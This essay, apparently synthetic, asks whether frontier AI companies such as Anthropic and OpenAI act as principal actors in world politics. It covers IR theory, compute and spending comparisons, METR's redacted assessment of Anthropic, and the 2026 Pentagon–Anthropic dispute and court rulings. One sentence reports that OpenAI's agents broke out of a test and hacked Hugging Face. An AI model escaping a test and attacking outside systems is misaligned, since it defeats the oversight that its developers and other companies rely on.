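# Private AI Companies and States as Actors in World Politics

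## What would make a company a principal actor in world politics?

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments now treat those systems as a source of national power. International relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, has mostly explained world politics through the choices of states. It has treated companies as things that states tax, regulate, protect or use. Scholars now disagree about whether this approach still works. Some think a few AI companies have become powers in their own right. Others see them as valuable property on the territory of one or two very strong states, which can take control of them whenever they choose.

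### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older software did one job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such a model instead of writing its rules by hand. The developer feeds a very large body of text, images or sound through layers of simple connected units. Whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights. After enough adjustments, the weights hold patterns that also work on new material.

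All this takes compute, meaning processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and so does running the finished model for users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A large state can afford this, though a university cannot, so money alone does not explain why companies do this work and governments mostly do not.

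A company that trains frontier AI is a frontier developer. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines the term in a way that a court can apply. It counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and it places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill also requires a state department to review the definitions every year, evidently because a fixed number soon becomes outdated in this field. For world politics, the relative sense of "frontier" matters more, since states worry about being behind their rivals, not about a particular number of operations.

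Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names seven American developers: three that began as AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four that did not (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Competition at the frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, maintain competitive models. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so it cannot cut off a customer, including a government, from using it.

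Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that states and companies hold different kinds of power. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. States retain power over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the companies themselves. If that is right, asking which side is "stronger" is not very useful, because the two kinds of power cannot be measured on one scale.

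### Why the theories start from states

No AI company has sovereignty, which is supreme legal authority over a territory and its people, recognised by other states. A company exists because some state's law lets people register it, and it owns its data centres because that state's courts and police will enforce its ownership. The state where a company has its legal base is its home state, and a foreign state where it operates is a host state. The United States is the home state of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the United Kingdom is the host state for any London office they have.

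States have no such authority above them. A company cheated by a supplier can sue, but a state under attack has no police to call and must rely on its own strength and its allies. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a common government rather than general disorder. Under anarchy, force is the last resort in any dispute, and Nye and Keohane (1971), in *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, observed that states "virtually monopolize" force on a large scale. An actor with soldiers can, in principle, overrule one without them, which is a good reason to begin with states.

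Nye and Keohane set out the strict form of the state-centred assumption in the conclusion to the same volume. On this view, states are the only significant actors, each state acts as a unit, and interests inside a country affect world politics only through its government. Everything else, including companies, geography and the weather, is part of the "environment" in which states act.

Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish sovereignty as an institution, a status that states reserve for themselves, from sovereignty as a practice, the work of governing, for which states often need companies. They find both in the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms through which European governments assert their authority over mostly foreign technology companies while relying on those companies to do part of the regulating.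 Srivastava and Bullock expect this mixture of cooperation and conflict to last. They do not share the expectation, which they attribute to Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, of a "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold powers once reserved for states.

### Where the main schools put companies

Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism, the most influential of the state-centred theories, with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz did not deny that companies matter. He sought to explain broad patterns, such as why states keep balancing against the strongest among them, through two features of the international system, the absence of a world government and the uneven spread of capabilities among the major states. Borrowing from economics, he described international politics by its great powers, much as an economist can describe a market by its few largest firms even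 though thousands of small ones trade in it.

Waltz later argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that only a change of the international system itself would make the theory obsolete, not a change in weaponry or in the number of great powers. This position is hard to refute with facts about AI. However capable the models become, a structural realist can count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as part of American power and DeepSeek and Alibaba as part of Chinese power, and leave the theory unchanged.

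Counting a company's capabilities as part of a state's power is correct only if the state can actually use them. If the company can withhold them, or can also supply a rival state, the count is wrong. The theory does not determine whether a company can do either in a given case.

Nye and Keohane used a broader definition of politics, which covered any relationship in which one actor deliberately uses resources, including threats, to get others to behave differently. An oil company that works to keep a friendly government stable is therefore behaving politically, even if no diplomat is involved. They listed the rise of autonomous organisations with "private foreign policies" among the effects of cross-border activity outside government control. Other effects on their list do not require such autonomy, since a company can make a state dependent, or give one government a means of influencing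 another, without choosing to.

Some of Nye and Keohane's evidence is weaker than it looks. They cited a finding that in 1965 about 85 companies each had annual sales larger than the gross national product of 57 voting members of the United Nations. This comparison overstates the companies' economic size, because sales include the value of everything a company bought from its suppliers, while national product counts only the value added. A company with large sales also cannot levy taxes or raise an army.

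Nye and Keohane's argument about prediction is better. An observer who knows the policies and capabilities of every government in a dispute may still get the outcome wrong if powerful companies are also involved. Even a state that would win a confrontation with a company may change its policy in advance to avoid one, which leaves no visible fight to study. Nye and Keohane still held that governments were the most important actors. They also held that governments were trying to control far more of economic life than they had before 1914, which is partly why they kept clashing with companies.

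The British political economist Susan Strange judged authority by its outcomes and cared less about what kind of organisation held it. In *Authority beyond the state*, a chapter of *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) argues that anyone who changes the choices open to others exercises authority, either directly or through what Strange called structural power. Banks, insurers and mafia bosses all qualify. This test captures influence that a legal definition would miss, but it also includes nearly everyone, so it would not be much use in a theory of world politics. For example, an insurer who raises premiums on oil tankers would count, because the higher premiums change the choices open to oil exporters.

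### Four tests

A principal actor is one whose own choices must be known to explain what happens in world politics. This definition is stricter than Nye and Keohane's for a "significant actor", which need only be somewhat autonomous, control substantial resources and have political relationships across borders. Four questions help check whether a company meets the stricter definition.

1. Aims: does the company have aims distinct from its home state's?
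2. Dependence: does it control something that states need?
3. Influence: do states change their behaviour because of it?
4. Resistance: can it hold its course when a state opposes it?

Every company passes the aims test trivially, since it wants revenue and no government exists to provide it. The more interesting aims are those that would lead a company to treat other countries differently from how its home government does. Apple, for example, is trying to stay neutral between the United States and China while its home government would like it to choose, according to Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on technology billionaires. There is reason to expect most companies to remain more tied to their home countries than their global reach suggests. Among 150 American multinationals of the 1960s, foreigners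 made up 21 percent of the employees and 1.5 percent of the managers, according to figures that Nye and Keohane quote.

The more easily a government can replace an AI company, the less it depends on that company. A government that could switch to a rival supplier within a month needs the product but not the particular company that sells it. The number of frontier developers and the gap in capability between their models therefore matter as much as how good the best model is.

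A company's influence shows in changes that trace back to a decision it made. States also adjust their policies around oil fields, but oil fields are not actors because they make no decisions. Changes made in anticipation of a company's response should count too, although they are hard to prove.

Resistance is the most difficult of the four to judge. It should be judged separately for home and host states, because a host state can usually shut a company out of one market, while the home state can reach its headquarters, its executives and its legal existence. Apple moved part of its supply chain to India and Vietnam as tensions with China rose, and the Trump administration still reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States. It also matters whether a state failed to make a company comply or never seriously tried. Chesterman points out that those who hold power over AI may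 have little incentive to use it. States are also rarely unified. When a court blocks a ministry's order against a company, the company can resist because another part of the same state protected it, which seems to be evidence about the rule of law at least as much as about corporate strength.

A company could lose every open dispute with a government and still be a principal actor if governments regularly changed their plans to avoid such disputes. A company could also qualify solely because states depend on it, but it would then be closer to a resource that states compete for.

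### IBM in France

Nye and Keohane recount that in the mid-1960s the United States wanted to slow France's development of nuclear weapons. It forbade IBM-France, the French arm of the American computer maker, to sell certain types of computers to the French government, rather than sending an ultimatum.

IBM meets the test for aims, at least modestly. A computer company has good reason to sell to a government that can pay, and Washington would have had little reason to forbid a sale that IBM did not want to make. IBM also meets the test for dependence, since withholding its machines could slow the French programme only if France had trouble getting equivalents elsewhere.

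IBM only partly meets the test of influence. Its position in France changed what the United States did by giving Washington a quieter option than a diplomatic confrontation, but this effect didn't depend on any decision by IBM. IBM fails the test of resistance to its home state. Its relation to its host state is less straightforward. France had sovereignty over the territory where IBM-France operated but still could not get the computers, because the company was under American authority and not because it was strong enough to resist France itself.

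Explaining this episode requires knowing what Washington wanted and that it could use IBM, but not what IBM wanted. IBM was therefore an important company in this affair but not a principal actor. This conclusion applies only to one order about one product, and IBM might come closer to being a principal actor on another issue or against a weaker government.

### The company and its founder

People often write "Musk" when they mean SpaceX, or "Altman" when they mean OpenAI. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (roughly, "Four people in power, four fates"), an August 2026 survey of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, is organized around the four people who run them. Its summary credits them with deciding the technological order of the next decade.

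The habit has some basis in company law. Many technology companies issue two classes of shares, one with extra votes, so a founder can sell most of the company and keep control of it. Atal and colleagues note that this lets founders use a company for their own political ends, even at some cost to its profits.

Still, the two kinds of power have different sources. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, briefly led the Department of Government Efficiency, a body that the Trump administration charged with streamlining public institutions. Technology billionaires together gave nearly $400 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. A very rich man could have received such an appointment or made a campaign donation even if his AI company had never trained a good model.

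A rough way to separate a company's leverage from its founder's is to imagine that the founder leaves tomorrow. The model weights, chips, engineers and government contracts would stay, so any leverage they give belongs to the company. The founder would take their personal fortune, public following and access to the president. Some cases are mixed. If a founder with a majority of the votes orders the company to refuse a government customer, the founder is using the company's leverage to pursue the founder's own aim. Nye and Keohane's definition allows for this, since a significant actor can be an individual. But it would be a mistake to attribute the aim to the company as if its board, staff and investors had shared it.

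Atal and colleagues also argue that technology founders exercise power largely through state capture, meaning that they gain control of public authority and turn it to private use. As they say, this challenges theories that set corporate power against state power. But it fits poorly with the claim that companies have independent power, since founders presumably capture a state because it can do things their companies cannot.

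## How much frontier AI capability do companies hold, compared with governments?

A government depends on a frontier developer only to the extent that it lacks what the developer has. Researchers measure the gap between companies and governments by counting inputs, such as chips and money, and outputs, such as finished models. The size of the gap varies by measure, but it is large on nearly all of them.

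### Compute

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Over that period, the total computing power of government and university machines grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of company machines grew by a factor of 2.7. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest known public machine, El Capitan at the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of the largest known private one, xAI's Colossus.

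These figures cover only machines that outsiders know about. Pilz and colleagues had few details even on Sunway OceanLight, the Chinese system that was first to pass 100,000 AI chips, so their data could easily be missing a secret government machine of moderate size. A secret machine big enough to reverse the result seems unlikely, because it would need as much electricity as a large city.

Epoch AI's newer figures count chips instead of whole machines. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It works from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and converts every chip into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, by comparing top speeds. Much of the remaining 29 percent is in a category labelled "Other", for which Epoch AI has no full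 breakdown, so the data give a minimum for companies' share and can't be used to work out how much governments own.

Most owners of AI hardware are not frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership, based on developers' statements about electric power, financial filings and Epoch's own study of large data centres.

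| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI put the world total at over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The five developers were therefore using at most about two-fifths of the total. Epoch AI likewise concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

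If Anthropic can reach the frontier on rented chips, a government with enough money could rent them too. A government's low share of chip ownership therefore limits it less than the 80 percent figure suggests. It would lack the staff to use the chips and the willingness to pay for them year after year.

### Money

In the best-known comparison of spending, *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations compares more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. The private figure is about 33 times the federal one.

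The two sums cover different periods. Federal fiscal year 2025 ran from October 2024 to September 2025, so it overlaps with calendar year 2024 by only three months. Private spending was rising steeply, so a private figure for the fiscal year would probably have been higher, and in this respect the ratio probably understates the gap.

The ratio also counts investment that doesn't fund research, which makes it too high. Investors' money pays for data centres, sales staff and advertising as well as experiments, and much of it goes to companies that build products on other people's models. But figures for private investment usually count only money from outside investors. If this one does, it omits whatever Google and Meta spend on AI research out of their own profits.

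The largest omission is probably on the government side, where the $3.3 billion excludes defence spending and presumably anything classified. If, for illustration, defence and secret programmes came to twice the civilian sum, and only a third of the private money paid for research, the government total would be $9.9 billion, the private total about $36 billion, and the ratio a little under 4. On the same assumption about private money, the government would have to spend eleven times its civilian budget to reach parity. It is therefore fairly safe to say that private spending is larger, but not that it is 33 times as large.

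OpenAI's spending allows a closer comparison. According to Epoch, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 compute budget, which must therefore have been around $17 billion. About half of its compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest to running models for users. If costs divided the same way, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research, or about two and a half times the whole federal civilian figure for nearly the same period. Including OpenAI's salaries would raise that multiple, but the federal figure excludes the Pentagon.

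Segal also quotes OpenAI researchers, who thought it plausible in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. This compares a whole industry's spending with the budgets of individual governments, and the United States is presumably an exception. The claim is probably right for most other countries, and a mid-sized one could not close the gap by moving money between ministries.

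### Models and staff

Companies trained all the leading models. On 3 December 2026 the best publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, and the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo. The usual statistics don't show this because they sort models by country. Segal, for example, credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024, China with 15 and Europe with three.

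Public bodies do train models. A Swiss public consortium built a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). In the United States, President Trump launched the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. The Swiss project gives its makers a model they fully control, and the Genesis Mission is meant to produce scientific results. Neither is an attempt to overtake Anthropic or OpenAI, and a government could reasonably want either without wanting to be at the frontier.

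There is less evidence on skilled staff. Segal reports that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers and that China trains close to half of the world's top tier. These figures are also by country rather than by employer, so they don't separate researchers at Google from those at Livermore, a government laboratory.

Some individuals have moved from government to companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, objected in a letter (House of Commons, 2026) that Matt Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford had previously advised the British prime minister on AI. Anthropic presumably gains his knowledge of how the British state works, so his move is not evidence of a shortage of engineers in government.

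### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models limit the companies' lead over governments, which can download these models and run them on their own machines. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on that date. An American agency that will not run a Chinese model therefore faces a lag of about six months instead of three.

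Other measurements give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. The gap is wider for hacking skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

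All these figures compare only public models. Developers have stronger models in-house, as Raschka notes, so the real gap to the frontier is larger by an unknown amount. The same lag in months also means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster.

Models behind the frontier can still be useful or dangerous. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The researchers started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. An intelligence service with no access to the best closed models could do the same.

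A government that downloads an open-weight model is independent for as long as that model is good enough, but it doesn't gain the ability to produce the next one. Open-weight models also come from companies, so a government that relies on them depends on Moonshot AI or Amazon continuing to publish them.

### Knowledge of unreleased systems

Outsiders can track an AI developer's chips and money, but mostly not its internal progress. The best view of that progress so far comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. For eleven weeks ending in late October 2026, METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic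 did not pay METR but supplied free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests largely on a capability index, which was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. The same calculation for models from all developers gave only 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

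Outsiders cannot check most of this. The terms of access let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

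An earlier episode suggests that differences between public and private versions can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The numbers barely differ, but the public version was much more confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from that July's models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

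Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, then asked for the unredacted report on 27 November. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a company's wish to keep secrets from competitors is no reason to keep them from a committee that can read them privately. That seems right as a reply to Anthropic's stated reason, unless the company doubts that the committee can keep a secret.

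As a result, a small nonprofit knew more about the pace of progress at Anthropic than the elected legislators of a major host state did. This does not show that Anthropic is unusually secretive. Anthropic gave METR access, and the November assessment covers no other company, so it is no evidence that OpenAI or Google would disclose more. In early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

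### What governments hold

Some parts of the state are better informed about frontier AI than legislators are. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", according to the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore (2026), answering David Reed's written question *USA*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the national standards agency.

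AISI and CAISI both do their own technical work. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks on networks. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from seven months earlier on the long ones. The gap for earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months. CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, though still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. These results roughly agree with Epoch's, which is some evidence that the official testers are competent.

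Testing a finished model shows what it can do, but much less about how fast the next one is coming, which was the subject of the redacted evidence at Anthropic. To judge that, an agency would need internal research data and people able to interpret them. METR found that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations even for specialists. This fits Chesterman's argument that companies increasingly control the expertise on which effective governance depends.

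Access is also largely voluntary. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (September 2026) lists as a possible question whether safety testing before release should become a legal duty. Onwurah wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In the United States, an order of June 2026 deals with pre-release access. The White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models is also voluntary, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

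Governments have two further assets that companies cannot buy. The first is classified data, without which some tests are hardly possible. Judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, for example, requires comparing its answers with secret designs. Governments can also change the law. Byrne's letters were requests, but Parliament could make disclosure a condition of selling AI services in Britain, and Congress could require it of companies based in the United States. An unused legal power is difficult to measure, but it should still count, because a company that expects a law may cooperate voluntarily to avoid one.

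### Holding and commanding

An actor holds a capability if it possesses or operates it, and commands it if it can decide what the capability does even when the operator objects. The US government both holds and commands the El Capitan supercomputer. In the IBM affair of the 1960s, it held none of the computers but still decided where they could go. Anthropic holds the weights of its models but runs them largely on other companies' chips, including some it rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

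Nearly all the figures on compute and spending measure what companies and countries hold, and they count the same resources under both. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China about 15 percent. Most of the American chips belong to companies, so one writer can cite them as evidence of corporate power and another as evidence of American power. The five largest owners are all based in the United States, but this is of limited use to the US government unless it can direct them.

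Segal has little doubt that in China the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it. For the United States, Segal considers it an open question whether companies or the state should govern AI. Counting chips cannot settle it, because it becomes clear who is in command only when a government and a company want different things.

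## What happened when the US government and AI companies clashed in 2026?

The US government and Anthropic clashed twice in 2026. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its last restrictions on military use of its model, Claude, and blacklisted the company when it refused. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, and Anthropic complied overnight. The company responded differently mostly because the government used a different kind of power each time.

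### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed, among other things, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, the use of weapons that pick and attack targets on their own). Judge Rita Lin set out this history, largely from undisputed facts, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

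Both limits were written rules that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk at the time and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. If Amodei was right about the law, limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses would not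 have protected anyone from those forms of surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it did not, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because treating Claude as too dangerous to use would undercut the claim that national defence needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

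### The orders of 27 February

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted an order for the Pentagon to issue a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from certain federal or defence work. He also barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

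The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging part. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic told the court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's post would have cut Anthropic off from much of the hardware that Claude runs on. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

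The Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the federal personnel office, which have no military role, all complied within days and stopped using Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, so another supplier was available. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei, who runs a direct competitor to OpenAI, dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

Meanwhile, the negotiations continued. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". It is hard to believe that Michael expected sabotage from a company he was close to signing with, although a negotiator can distrust a supplier and still want its product on better terms.

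### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of the armed forces statutes dates from a 2010 bill and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. According to the legal publication Lawfare, FASCSA normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, while section 3252 gives neither. Lawfare knew of no American company that the government had previously designated under either law.

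Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under FASCSA. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

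On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly and called the legal questions "novel and difficult", in a passage reprinted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

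The D.C. Circuit also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic can affect its models before or after it delivers them, and much of the litigation came to depend on the answer. Lin found it undisputed that once Claude is on the Pentagon's systems, it does not change by itself and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. Michael had told her court on 17 March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but he dropped the point in his next declaration a week later. Anthropic has much more influence before delivery, because it trains each new version and shapes its behavior.

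Lin did not think this made Anthropic a potential saboteur, because any AI supplier could tamper with its next version and the Pentagon tests each new Claude before using it. She thought Congress meant section 3252 for hidden attacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its records did not show that anyone had considered milder measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked both the contractor ban and Trump's government-wide order, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

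A month later, on 25 September, the government won in Washington when Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas reasoned that the broader law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives. He accepted that Anthropic meant well, but thought that the Pentagon would always need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic could build its own restrictions into them. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the wording of the statutes they applied.

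Lin and Katsas differ more seriously over free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to punish people or companies for criticising it. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, partly because Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

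There is evidence for both explanations. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation to the contract term, and the government had taken no action against Anthropic during its earlier years of campaigning for AI safety. But while a dispute over a military contract can explain why the military dropped Claude, it doesn't easily explain why the housing finance regulator did too. The refusal probably caused the exclusion from Pentagon work, and anger at the public dispute probably made the rest of the punishment so broad. Since the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion and Lin reviewed all the rest, the two rulings may conflict less than they appear to.

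In practice, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and defence work, while other agencies may still use it. Contractors have more freedom than Hegseth's post suggested. Government lawyers told Lin's court that Hegseth's orders did not stop contractors from using Claude outside Pentagon work, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

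On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also complained that it had less chance to defend itself than alleged foreign terrorist organisations have. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

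In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three reversals are weak evidence unless we know how many petitions failed. The petition for rehearing was still undecided on 20 November, and apparently in early December too.

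### Elected control and the right to refuse

The government had a better case than its leaders' posts suggested. A military that builds a model into its operations cannot easily replace it during a battle. Michael told Lin's court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin took this as an offer of flexibility, but it would have left the decision with Anthropic while an operation was under way.

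Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. This incident is weaker evidence because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Another argument concerns democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Fried makes a related point in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Someone has to decide what counts as an autonomous weapon or as mass surveillance, and in a democracy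 that job normally belongs to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If every supplier drew the lines differently, the same operation could comply with one company's terms and break another's.

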